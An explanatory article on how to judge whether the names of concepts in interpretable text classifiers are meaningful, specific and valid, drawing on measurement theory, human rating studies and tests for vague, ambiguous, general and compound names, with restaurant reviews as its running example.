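# Measuring whether natural-language concept names are meaningful, specific and valid

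## Concept names and what is asked of them

A text concept bottleneck model classifies text in two steps. It first scores the text on a list of named concepts, such as "Food Quality" or "Menu Variety". It then predicts a label (a class or rating) from those scores alone. The scores are called a bottleneck because any information they don't capture is lost. The idea started in image classification, where experts wrote the concepts by hand. It spread to text as language models became able to write and score the concepts themselves.

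These models are appealing because anyone can read their explanations, such as "three stars, because the food scored well and the menu badly." But readers will only understand such an explanation correctly if the names match what the scores measure. If a reader takes "Menu Variety" to mean the number of dishes when the scores really follow how unusual the dishes are, they will misunderstand how the model works, and the accuracy of the star ratings will not reveal the mistake. So people who build or audit these models need ways to judge a list of names.

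### A classifier for restaurant reviews

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built a model of this kind for restaurant reviews from OpenTable, each with a rating from one to five stars. For every concept on the list, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reads the review and answers a question about it. The answer becomes a number: typically +1 if the review speaks well of that aspect, −1 if it speaks badly, 0 if it is unclear or silent. A linear regression then combines the numbers:

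predicted stars = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the review's score on concept i, wᵢ is the weight the regression learned for that concept from rated reviews, and b is a constant. A large weight marks a concept that matters across all reviews, so the weights explain the model as a whole, while the scores explain its prediction for one review.

Two sample reviews show why the choice of concepts matters. One reviewer praises the food and atmosphere but finds the menu limited, and gives three stars. The other praises the food, atmosphere and choice, and gives five. If the only concepts are "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere", both reviews score (+1, +1), so the model predicts the same rating for both, whatever its weights. If "Menu Variety" is added, the three-star review scores −1 on it and the five-star review scores +1. With invented weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 and a constant of 3, the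 model would predict 3.7 stars for the first review and 4.7 for the second.

GPT-4 adds to the list of concepts. It receives reviews that have similar concept scores but whose ratings the current model gets wrong, and it proposes a concept that might separate them. Another prompt corrects faults in the wording. The concept stays if it improves rating predictions by more than a set margin, whether or not anybody understands it. No person reads the name before it enters the model. The process stops after 30 rounds.

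### What stands behind a name

The name is the short part of a longer entry. Ludan and colleagues give the language model a worked example, "Build Quality", meant for product reviews:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Definition | How well made and durable the product is, including its materials and design |
| Question | What the review says about build quality |
| Permitted answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
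| Scoring guide | Positive for sturdy construction or good materials; negative for flimsy or easily broken products; uncertain for vague or mixed remarks; not applicable if the review is silent |
| Score mapping | Positive +1, negative −1, the other two 0 |

A reader of the explanation may see only the name and the weight, while the language model that scores the reviews uses the whole entry, so the two can understand the concept differently. For "Menu Variety" the question is "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?", so a review that raves about six dishes nobody else in town serves might well score +1, even though the name doesn't mention originality. The score mapping also doesn't distinguish a review with mixed remarks about the menu from one that never mentions it, since both score 0. Interpreting a grade for a name therefore requires knowing whether the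 raters saw the name alone or the whole entry.

### Which came first, the name or the feature?

In the restaurant model, the concept is named first and the language model uses that name to score texts, so the risk is that it scores them wrongly. To check the scores, Ludan and colleagues had students from a graduate AI class answer the same questions about the same texts. For restaurant reviews, the median correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' was 0.814 (1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated). For another of their models, which classifies news stories as real or fake, the median was 0.317. The low correlation came mostly from concepts such as "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 treated texts as open to fact-checking although it had no outside source to consult.

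A low correlation does not by itself show that the scorer is at fault. The researchers recorded "uncertain" where the students reached no clear majority, so a name that nobody can apply may also lower the correlation. Today's language models read much better than the GPT-4 of 2023 and should make fewer plain scoring errors, but better reading does not supply facts that the text lacks.

A name can also be chosen after training. A neural network computes many internal numbers for each text, and training may turn one of them into a useful signal, called a learned feature, without anyone having decided what it stands for. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a common way to name such a feature, which is to give a language model the passages on which the feature is most active and ask it to describe what the feature detects. The result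 might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". These names are often too broad, and some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single name could fit them. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal numbers through a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, can yield features that are easier to name, but they still have to be named separately. For that reason, *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, distinguishes "feature" from "concept" and ties concepts to descriptions in ordinary language.

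Some text concept bottleneck models also find concepts first and name them afterwards. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) have a small language model tag each text with topics. They then group similar tags and name each group from the fifteen tags nearest its centre. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" end up under "supernatural entities". The method in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) departs further from the written list by learning concept dimensions at several layers of the network.

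A learned feature's scores are already given, and the risk is giving it the wrong name. Political scientists face this problem with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, ran one on 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators and got a topic whose top words included "health", "care", "affordable", "medicaid" and "medicare". After reading 50 typical posts as well as the word lists, the researchers called it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Assistants who saw only the word lists called it "Planned Parenthood". The name matters because finding that female legislators talk more about health care is quite different from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights. More than half of the twenty articles that Ying and colleagues found in three leading journals gave readers nothing beyond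 word lists to support their topic names.

When a name does not match the texts, the fix depends on whether the name or the feature came first. If the name came first, the builder can rewrite the question or the scoring guide, or replace the scorer. If the feature came first, the scores stay as they are and the builder has to change the name.

Testing a concept's name requires deciding which texts the name should match. A concept fires on a text when its score there is above a chosen threshold. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is positive. Bhan and colleagues, when testing how easily a concept can be detected, set the threshold at the median score, so every concept fires on about half of the texts, however rare its subject is. This threshold alone could make a good name like "supernatural entities" look wrong.

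### Meaningfulness, specificity and validity

Meaningfulness is how readily people understand a name and can say what would count as an instance. Specificity is how narrowly and definitely the name picks out texts. Validity is the degree to which the name describes the texts on which its concept fires, and only those. A name can have any two of these without the third, as some invented examples about restaurant reviews show.

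The name "complains about slow service" is clear enough to be meaningful and narrow enough to be specific. It is not valid if the concept fires on reviews that complain about prices instead.

"Mentions food" is also clear, and if the concept fires on exactly the reviews that mention food, the name is meaningful and valid. But it is not specific, because nearly every restaurant review mentions food and the name therefore barely distinguishes one review from another.

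The name "litotes about the meal" refers to a specific turn of phrase, praise by denying the opposite, as in "not bad at all". If the concept fires on exactly the reviews that use it, the name is specific and valid. But the name isn't meaningful to most diners, because they don't know what litotes is. This is easier to fix than a lack of specificity or validity, since a one-line definition would be enough.

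The properties also depend on different things. Meaningfulness depends on the reader, so a literature class would easily understand "litotes". Specificity depends on the collection, and "Mentions food" would be a specific concept among reviews of hardware shops. Validity depends on the scores, so retraining the model or moving the threshold can make an unchanged name invalid. A single overall grade would hide these differences. The three properties also don't cover everything that can go wrong. "Overall Restaurant Quality", a concept that appeared when Ludan and colleagues repeated their training runs, is easy to understand, but anyone who applies it has already largely decided the star rating.

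### Why reliability comes before validity

The words "reliability" and "validity" come from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with how to measure things, including things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adopt a short version: reliability asks whether a measurement can be repeated, validity whether it is right. Their simplest example is a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error,

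ĥₙ = h + εₙ

and with a decent ruler the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings closes in on h. Now take the heights that people report on dating websites. Men and women both add something, and men add more. Someone who reports the same inflated figure every time is perfectly reliable and still wrong, and averaging will not help.

Unreliable measures fail in a cruder way. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a scoring model gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. We can tell that something is wrong with these scores without knowing how good the teacher was.

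Reliability has to come first for concept names, as a simple example shows. Two people decide, yes or no, whether "Menu Variety" applies to each of 100 reviews, and they disagree on 40. If each review has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 40, so at least one of them has made 20 or more mistakes. Agreement would not show that they were right, because even if they had agreed on all 100, both could still be wrong every time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares annotators to witnesses, who make it hard for others to know what happened when they contradict each other, but who may simply share a prejudice when they agree.

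High agreement between annotators does not make their annotations correct, because they may all misread a vague instruction in the same way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several of the ten knew that agreement does not guarantee correctness, but they generally felt they had to reach high agreement for outsiders to accept their data. Consistency can also be checked by asking the same person again later, but hardly anyone does this. By one count that Harvey and colleagues cite, 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research report it.

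Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say that establishing it takes argument as well as numbers. A concept name can likewise fit its texts better or worse.

### The order of work

Rating the names comes first, because it takes little effort and needs no texts. The next step is to find names that are vague, compound, or restate the label. This is best done before anyone applies the names to texts, because disagreement has several causes that look alike in the data, and removing faulty names early prevents some of it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish annotators who ignore the instructions from instructions that are ambiguous, texts that lack the needed information, and judgments that depend on personal values. They cite managers who blamed low agreement on carelessness and refused to pay large groups of workers, when such widespread disagreement more likely came from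 ambiguous instructions or texts that lacked the needed information.

People then apply the surviving names to texts, which shows how reliable each name is. This step should come before comparing the names with the texts on which their concepts fire, because that comparison makes sense only once each name has a reasonably stable reading.

The decision about which steps to automate comes last, because automatic measurements have to be checked against human results. These steps could be done by automatic scores or by LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate a name or decide whether it applies to a text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses measurement theory to examine LLM judges, including whether their scores track other measurements of the same thing. That test is only as good as the other measurements. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure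 gives a false sense of security, so agreement between two automatic scores is little evidence that either is valid.

Even then, a model can do some of the steps better than others. It may match people at deciding which of a thousand reviews "Menu Variety" applies to, but it can only predict whether people understand the name.

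## Asking people to rate concept names

Asking people is the simplest way to find out whether they understand a concept name such as "Menu Variety". Their answers depend on who they are, what else they can see and how the question is worded, so two rating studies of the same list can produce different results even if both are done correctly.

### Who does the rating

The people who build a system often rate its concept names themselves, because they know the task and don't need to be paid. In Ludan et al. (2023), three of the paper's authors checked the concepts that GPT-4 had written for six datasets for five kinds of fault, and settled disagreements by simple majority.

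| Aspect | What counted as a fault | Share of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The concept repeats another one on the list | 25% |
| Leakage | The concept gives away the label | 15% |
| Difficulty | The concept is harder to judge than the label itself | 9% |
| Objectivity | The concept is a matter of personal opinion | 6% |
| Relevance | The concept has nothing to do with the task | 1% |

"Leakage" here means that a concept's name restates the label, as "Overall Restaurant Quality" does. The rates are averages across datasets that differed a good deal. The list for judging the sentiment of lines of poetry had many faults of nearly every kind except irrelevance, while the main fault in the list for hate speech was repetition. One concept can have several faults, so the share of concepts with at least one is somewhere between 25% and 56%, the sum of the rates. The 2023 version of GPT-4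 wrote all the concepts, so the rates are a poor guide to the lists that today's models write.

The authors were well placed to find redundancy and leakage because they knew the whole list of concepts and exactly what the model predicts. But none of the five questions is about whether an ordinary reader would understand the name. Objectivity comes closest, but a name like "litotes about the meal" would pass that test even though most diners wouldn't understand it. Authors would be poor judges of this anyway, because they have read the concept's definition and can't easily imagine seeing the name without it, and because they want their method to look good.

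Blinding helps when authors do the rating themselves. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of ways to steer what a language model writes, the authors scored 1,200 pieces of text without knowing where each came from. For concept names, the organiser can hide which system wrote a name and how much weight the model gives it, and can mix in names from another source, though authors may still recognise names from their own system.

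Outsiders don't have this trouble, but not all outsiders are suitable raters. *Improving Explanations* (2026), which deals with choosing model inputs that people understand, defines the proper raters as the audience for the explanations. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms, are a fair substitute for readers of restaurant reviews, since most crowd workers eat out, but would be a bad one for patent examiners, who might find a name obvious that a crowd worker has never seen.

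### What showing texts does to a rating

A rater can see the name alone, the name with its definition, or the name with some texts. A rater who sees only the name is in the position of someone reading an explanation. Adding the definition tests whether the whole entry makes sense. Adding texts changes the question, because the rater learns what the name means from them.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, showed texts. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns its concepts during training, and GPT-4o then sums up each one in at most ten words. Paid participants, 42 of them across this and a related task, saw the summary next to the three texts on which the concept was most active, with the relevant parts highlighted. They answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

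- whether the highlighted parts had a consistent meaning
- whether that meaning was clear and easy to identify
- whether the concept had to do with the task
- whether the concept was easy for people to understand

Three people rated each concept. ECO-Concept scored higher than three rival methods on all four questions and in all seven classification tasks. This is decent evidence that its concepts are more coherent than the rivals', but weaker evidence about the names. Someone who has just read three highlighted complaints about slow waiters will probably find even "Temporal Service Aspects" clear. Raters also see only the three strongest texts for each concept, so the ratings don't reflect the more doubtful cases.

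Some studies ask raters only whether a concept name fits the text, not whether the name is clear. For *CURE* (2025), a method for making text classifiers rely less on misleading shortcuts, seven people rated how accurately GPT-4o's concepts reflected particular texts. The average was 4.31 out of 5 for Yelp reviews and 3.81 for film reviews, on only ten examples each. Because the raters judged only fit, they could fairly give a name as broad as "Mentions food" a 5, and should give a perfectly clear name a 1 if it was attached to the wrong review.

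The same person can give both kinds of rating. The rater first judges the name alone, then sees the definition and then the texts, and can't go back to change the first rating. If the rating rises sharply when the definition appears, the name needs to be rewritten or always shown with its definition. If a clear name fits the texts badly, either the name is wrong or, in a model where the name came first, the scorer is wrong.

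### Questions and scales

The most careful work on designing the questions concerns tabular data rather than text. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand a model's inputs, such as "Credit Score" or "Neoplasm Stage". They drafted questions from earlier research, revised them with six experts and two small groups of laypeople, and tested them on 89 more people, who complained mostly about long sentences and hard words. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine inputs. The final questionnaire has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

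The answers fell into two groups, one about understanding ("I know what this feature represents") and one about whether the input ought to be used ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). The researchers tested this by comparing a statistical model in which one underlying attitude drives all the answers with a model that has two. For numerical inputs, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and observed correlations was 0.185 with one attitude and 0.034 with two, where anything up to 0.08 counts as a good fit. The two attitudes were distinct but correlated, at 0.48 for numerical inputs and 0.71 for categorical ones.

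Averaging all ratings into one "quality" score mixes a concept name's clarity with its relevance. "Waiter's Star Sign" is easy to understand but useless for predicting star ratings, so if raters mark it down for relevance, the average will make it look unclear. Questions about relevance belong in a separate column or a separate study.

The questionnaire's statement about units can be dropped, because concepts in a text model have no units. The statement "I understand all possible values of the categorical feature" works well for a concept with four permitted answers. The presentation in a newer study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, is also worth copying. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) told raters what the model predicts and asked them to imagine a customer being refused a loan "because their Credit Score was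 56.95", so raters judged the name in the kind of sentence where they would meet it.

A scale from "disagree" to "agree" leaves each rater to decide how much understanding deserves a 4. Describing the points helps if raters can check whether each description applies. *CURE* labels every point, but raters have to guess the difference between "very accurately" and "extremely accurately". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a better lowest point for judging fit, which covers a text that "merely uses related vocabulary without actually being about that concept". An example is a review that mentions a waiter dropping the menu, when the concept is menu variety. The description was written for an LLM judge, but human raters need it just as much.

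### How many raters, and what to do with their answers

The average of n independent ratings has a standard error (its typical distance from the average one would get by asking everybody) of

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much single ratings spread. On the 2025 questionnaire the spread for each statement was between 0.83 and 1.22 points. Taking s = 1, the standard error is 0.58 with three raters, 0.32 with ten and 0.18 with thirty. So if one name averages 3.6 and another 4.2, the difference could easily be chance with three or even ten raters for each name, and probably isn't with thirty. The three raters per concept that Sun and colleagues used are enough to compare whole methods, where many concepts are averaged together, but not to rank single names.

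People also differ in how generous they are. Rossberg and colleagues (2026) had participants rate complete explanations. Of the variation that the type of explanation didn't account for, 55% in one dataset and 80% in the other came from some participants consistently giving higher marks than others. A name that is assigned to generous raters will therefore look clearer than it is. The best protection is to have everyone rate every name. That gets tiring with long lists, so the usual compromise is balanced random assignment. In *Through the LENS* (2026), a study of concepts inside models that handle images and text, 40 people each rated 20 of 80 outputs, so that every output got ten ratings.

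Averaging ratings can hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as 4, 4 and 3, but the 1 may come from the only rater who noticed a second meaning. Majority voting discards that rater's answer. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, two or more of them will notice it only 22% of the time, while at least one will notice it 66% of the time. The 2023 audit may therefore have undercounted faults that are easy to miss. Acting on every objection brings more false alarms, but a false alarm only requires checking the name again.

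If a list really needs one number per name, the formula in *Through the LENS* is less forgiving than an average. It combines two mean ratings, A for how well a generated text matches a concept and F for how fluent the text is:

H = 2AF / (A + F)

If A = 2 and F = 0, the result is 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 1. Zero is the right score for a name that is very clear but describes none of its texts. Reporting the two ratings separately is still better, because one can then see what to fix.

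### Choosing between names instead of grading them

Ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In 2026, Rossberg and colleagues collected about 30 ratings for each input, and the averages ranged only from 3.52 to 4.52 for a telephone company's customer data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for medical data. Most inputs may have been easy to understand. People may also overestimate their understanding or be reluctant to admit confusion. Even inputs that looked simple could get low ratings, as "hearing (right)" did, possibly because of its units.

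Asking people to choose between two options can reveal differences that don't show up in grades. The researchers built one model from the most informative inputs and another from inputs that were both informative and rated as easy to understand. When 59 people graded the models' explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, those from the second kind of model scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, and either difference could be due to chance. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and picked the one they understood better. They chose the second kind of model in 185 of 300 cases for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data, which is more often than chance would explain. These choices also suggest that the ratings of single inputs reflected real differences, although people were still reporting how well they felt they understood.

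Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, used forced choices on the concepts themselves. Participants saw two sets of photographs and two lists of seven concepts, and chose the list that better described the difference. They preferred lists from people to lists from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in 69% of cases. To turn such choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a strength θᵢ such that

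P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Two names of equal strength each have an even chance of winning, and a name whose strength is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. The method is good for choosing between "Menu Variety" and "Range of Dishes". Because one name always wins, even when both are baffling, the method can't show whether either is good enough.

### A form for the restaurant example

The form below is for "Menu Variety". It opens with the kind of sentence the model would produce: "We predict three stars, partly because the review scored badly on Menu Variety." Raters can't go back to an earlier part of the form.

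| The rater sees | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The name, in the sentence above | 1. What might a diner write that would score well on Menu Variety? | One sentence of your own |
| | 2. How well do you know what the name means? | 1 = no idea; 2 = guessing; 3 = roughly, but many reviews would puzzle me; 4 = well, but a few reviews would puzzle me; 5 = I could explain it to another diner |
| | 3. Could it also mean something else? | No, or write the other meaning |
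| | 4. Out of 100 restaurant reviews, how many would mention it? | A number |
| The definition and scoring guide as well | 5. Is this what you thought it meant? | Yes, partly or no |
| Six reviews, without the model's scores | 6. What does each review say about menu variety? | Good, bad, mixed or unclear, or nothing |
| The model's scores for the six reviews | 7. How many of the scores look right to you? | 0 to 6 |

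Questions 1 to 3 are about meaningfulness. The written sentence checks the answers to question 2. If one rater writes "there were forty dishes" and another writes "I'd never seen anything like it on a menu", and both give themselves a 5, the name is clear to both but means different things to them. Question 4 gives a rough idea of specificity, and the last two questions give a first impression of validity. The six reviews should include two that scored +1, two that scored −1 and two that scored 0, in random order. Otherwise a rater who says "good" every time could appear accurate.

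Ten or twelve names per person is about enough. Rossberg and colleagues chose this number in 2026 to avoid tiring people out. Including a made-up name such as "Culinary Tensility" also helps, because a rater who gives it a 5 isn't reading the names. Barua and colleagues used lists of random words in a similar way, and excluded the 35 of their 300 participants who fell for them more than once.

### Tasks with a right answer

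Researchers can check a rater's answer if the task is to pick out the reviews that a name describes, but they can't show that a rating of 5 for "I know what this means" is wrong.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, ran a large study of this kind with images. In their classifier, LaBo, the language model GPT-3 writes phrases about each class, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for badgers, and a second model, CLIP, scores how well each image matches each phrase. The researchers tested 100 phrases from each of eleven datasets. Crowd workers, 477 in all, saw a phrase and a set of images and selected the images it described, with three people for each phrase. This gave two measures:

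factuality = images selected / 10 images of the class that the phrase is about

groundability = images selected / the 10 images that CLIP scored highest for the phrase

Factuality measures whether the phrase is true of badgers. Groundability measures whether people and CLIP use the phrase in the same way, which is much closer to measuring whether a name is valid. Factuality averaged 24.0% and groundability 14.1%.

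The workers could also report that a phrase made no sense, used words they didn't know or described nothing visible. At least two of the three workers reported these problems for 8.0%, 10.2% and 4.8% of the phrases, respectively. So at least 77% of the phrases counted as understandable and visual, but people selected only one or two of the ten images that CLIP ranked as the best matches.

Some of that gap has causes other than poor phrases. A phrase can be true of badgers without being visible in every photograph of one, and two of the datasets had very blurry images. LaBo also favours phrases that separate one class from the others. When the researchers picked phrases at random instead, groundability rose to 22.5%, so this preference for specific phrases may explain part of the low score. The attention check may also have excluded careful workers. Each set included two images from other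 classes, and the researchers normally discarded the answers of anyone who selected one, 18% of the total. But a careful worker might select such an image because it fits a phrase like "small and black". CLIP is also an old model. The design can still be used for text, with reviews in place of images.

Some tasks with a right answer don't test the name. Sun and colleagues also showed people four highlighted passages, three from one concept and one intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. People succeeded 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. But they could do this without seeing any name, so the result shows that the passages belong together, not what to call them. Label intrusion does test the name, because it asks people to find a wrong name among right ones.

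People's confidence is a poor measure of whether their answers are correct. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), 14 people used displays of concepts to guess a model's output, and they were more confident with the new method's displays than with an older method's (8.44 against 5.98 out of 10). The paper takes this as a sign of greater conceptual clarity. Results from Sun and colleagues give reason for caution about that inference. People who judged beer reviews without an explanation were right 80.8% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.52. With ECO-Concept's explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 98.3% of the time, but their confidence was slightly lower, at 4.45.

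### Why a clear name can still go wrong

A clarity rating records how clear one person finds a name. It doesn't show whether other people take the name to mean the same thing. Most people would rate "Good Value" as perfectly clear, but some diners use it for cheap food and others for food worth its price. These two groups would disagree about whether the name applies to an expensive restaurant that was worth the money.

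Raters also tend to picture easy cases. When rating "Menu Variety", they think of a long or short menu, not of a review that praises the range of wines but never mentions the food. Applying the name to a set of real reviews quickly turns up harder cases like this.

Sometimes people understand a concept's name, but the text doesn't give them enough information to judge the concept, as with "Fact Checking" in Ludan and colleagues' fake-news model. For the typical concept in that model, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the students on only 54.9% of texts, compared with 89.3% for restaurant reviews.

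It therefore helps to let people say when they are unsure. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators used written definitions to decide whether "ambition" was present in 397 texts and "envy" in 500, and they could mark a text as borderline. They agreed well, scoring 0.75 for both concepts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The borderline texts are a good place to start when revising a definition, because they show where a name that seemed clear became hard to apply.

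## Finding vague and compound names

Raters who call a concept name "vague" may mean any of four faults, each of which needs a different repair. In the strict sense, a vague name has borderline cases, which are texts where it is unclear whether the name applies. A general name clearly applies to most texts. An ambiguous name has two separate readings, and a compound name joins two properties.

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
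|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Long wait" | Some people would call 25 minutes long and others wouldn't |
| General | "Mentions a person" | Nearly every review mentions a waiter, a friend or a cook |
| Ambiguous | "Hot food" | Food can be spicy or at a high temperature |
| Compound | "Slow or rude service" | A review can complain about one without the other |

People often mistake general names for vague ones. "Mentions a person" is general, but hardly any review leaves doubt about whether it mentions somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a clearer example, "prime number", which covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. A word can also be ambiguous, vague and general at once. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young person. In the second sense it is also vague, because nobody can say on which day childhood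 ends, and general, because it covers both boys and girls.

### Vague names

Vagueness shows in how people apply a word. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people agree that a car is a vehicle, but they disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is one. To test whether "long wait" is vague, several people could apply the name to twenty reviews with waits of different lengths, then do it again two weeks later. If everyone agrees about five minutes and two hours, but the answers for 20 to 40 minutes vary between people and between sessions, the name is vague. If a name is ambiguous, people tend to disagree with each other, but each person sticks to one reading.

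A rater may hesitate because the text lacks information, not because the name is vague. If a review says only "we waited ages for the bill", nobody can tell how long the wait was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that more information would settle from cases that no information could settle, and only the second kind makes a word vague. It therefore helps to ask a hesitant rater, "What else would you need to know?" An answer such as "how many minutes it took" means that a fact is missing, whereas a rater who knows that it took 25 minutes and still can't decide has found a borderline case.

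The usual way to fix a vague name like "long wait" is to set a cut-off, such as "waited more than 30 minutes". The ordinary meaning of "long wait" doesn't single out 30 minutes, so the builder is choosing a new concept. The encyclopedia recommends judging such choices by their simplicity, closeness to ordinary use and fruitfulness. This cut-off is simple, but it won't be much use if few diners report their waits in minutes. A cut-off also can't fix "good service", which leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them. Its definition has to list the qualities and explain what to do when the waiter is quick but unfriendly.

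A vague name can also be the accurate one. If a concept's score rises gradually with waiting time, "long wait" describes the concept better than a name with an exact cutoff.

### Ambiguous names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests for ambiguity that don't require any texts. One is to affirm and deny the word in the same sentence. "The curry was hot but not hot" makes sense if the curry was spicy and lukewarm, so "hot food" is ambiguous. "The dish was seafood but not seafood" is a contradiction, so "seafood" is general rather than ambiguous, even though it covers both fish and shellfish.

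Another test applies the word once to two things that call for different meanings. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because colours are light when they aren't dark and feathers are light when they aren't heavy. A further test is to try writing a single definition that covers all uses of the word. "Brother of a parent" covers uncles on both sides of the family, so "uncle" is not ambiguous. "Hot" is ambiguous because a definition covering both spicy curry and steaming soup would have to list two meanings.

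Grammar can cause ambiguity too. The encyclopedia's example is "superfluous hair remover", which may mean a remover of superfluous hair or an unnecessary hair remover. Similarly, "limited menu complaints" could mean complaints about a limited menu or a small number of complaints about the menu. Concept names are prone to this because they are short and often leave out words like "about".

These tests work badly when a name's possible meanings overlap. "Good Value" can mean cheap or worth the price, and many meals are both, so people may disagree about whether "it was good value but not good value" makes sense. Asking raters to write down what they think such a name means is safer. The tests also find double meanings that don't matter in practice. For example, "server" in "friendly server" could mean a computer, but people reading restaurant reviews would not take it that way.

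Having a language model apply the name to texts is a poor way to find ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model has to choose one interpretation when it applies a rubric, such as one OpenAI proposed for detecting "political bias". If a model always takes "hot food" to mean spicy food, its scores may be perfectly consistent, but they won't show that the name has another meaning. It is better to ask the model what else the name could mean.

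### General names

The test for generality is to count. Let p be the share of texts in the collection to which the name applies. Learning that the name applies to a particular text then gives a reader

I = −log₂ p

bits of information. Each bit halves the number of texts that the reader could be dealing with. Among 1,000 reviews, a name that applies to half of them narrows the field to 500, which is one bit. A name that applies to 2% narrows it to 20, which is 5.6 bits.

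| Share of texts (p) | Bits when the name applies | Average bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what could make people interpret 262 survey questions differently. They sorted the models' remarks under headings such as "Vague term or phrase" and "Double barreled". "Vague term or phrase" applied to 98% of the sets of remarks, so learning that it applied to a particular set provides only 0.03 bits of information. Metheney and Yehle concluded that they had defined this heading too broadly and did not interpret its results.

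Rarity is no merit in itself, however. "Mentions a waiter called Barnaby" might apply to one review in a thousand and so carry ten bits, but it would tell a reader almost nothing about the other 999. The last column of the table takes this into account by averaging over the texts to which the name applies and those to which it doesn't:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This average is highest at 50%. It isn't a complete measure of quality either, because a rare concept such as food poisoning can matter a great deal when it occurs.

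Adding details can also make a name apply to fewer texts, as in "slow service on a Tuesday from a waiter in glasses". The formula would assign infinite information to a name that applies to no text. But each added detail is another way the name can be wrong about the texts on which its concept fires.

Comparing p with how often the concept fires is more useful. If "Mentions food" applies to 95% of reviews but its concept fires on only 10%, the name is too broad, and a narrower one may fit. If the concept also fires on 95%, the name may be accurate, and the builder should ask whether the concept is worth keeping. Estimating p for a rare name takes many texts. If a name applies to 4 out of 200 randomly chosen reviews, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% (7.6 to 4.3 bits).

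One can also measure a concept's breadth without looking at its name. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how similar the images that activate a concept are to each other, giving more weight to stronger activations. They treat low similarity as a sign of a broad concept, so "tennis" should score lower than "tennis racket". But a concept that activates on both tennis and teapots would also score low, even though it mixes unrelated subjects rather than covering one broad subject.

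### The split test for compound names

Suppose a concept named "slow or rude service" fires on 100 reviews. To test the name, someone reads each review and judges separately whether it complains about slowness and whether it complains about rudeness.

| | Rude | Not rude |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 70 |
| Not slow | 5 | 5 |

The full name describes 95 of the reviews, "slow service" alone describes 90, and "rude service" alone describes 25. Adding "or rude" to "slow service" gains only 5 reviews, whereas adding "slow" to "rude service" gains 70, so "slow service" looks like the better name.

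Whether to drop "rude" from the name depends on how many reviews in the whole collection complain about rudeness alone. If there are only these 5, the concept fires on all of them, so it does respond to rudeness and the longer name is right; rudeness without slowness is just rare. If there are 300, the concept fires on fewer than 2% of them, so it probably ignores rudeness, and "or rude" would wrongly describe the other 295.

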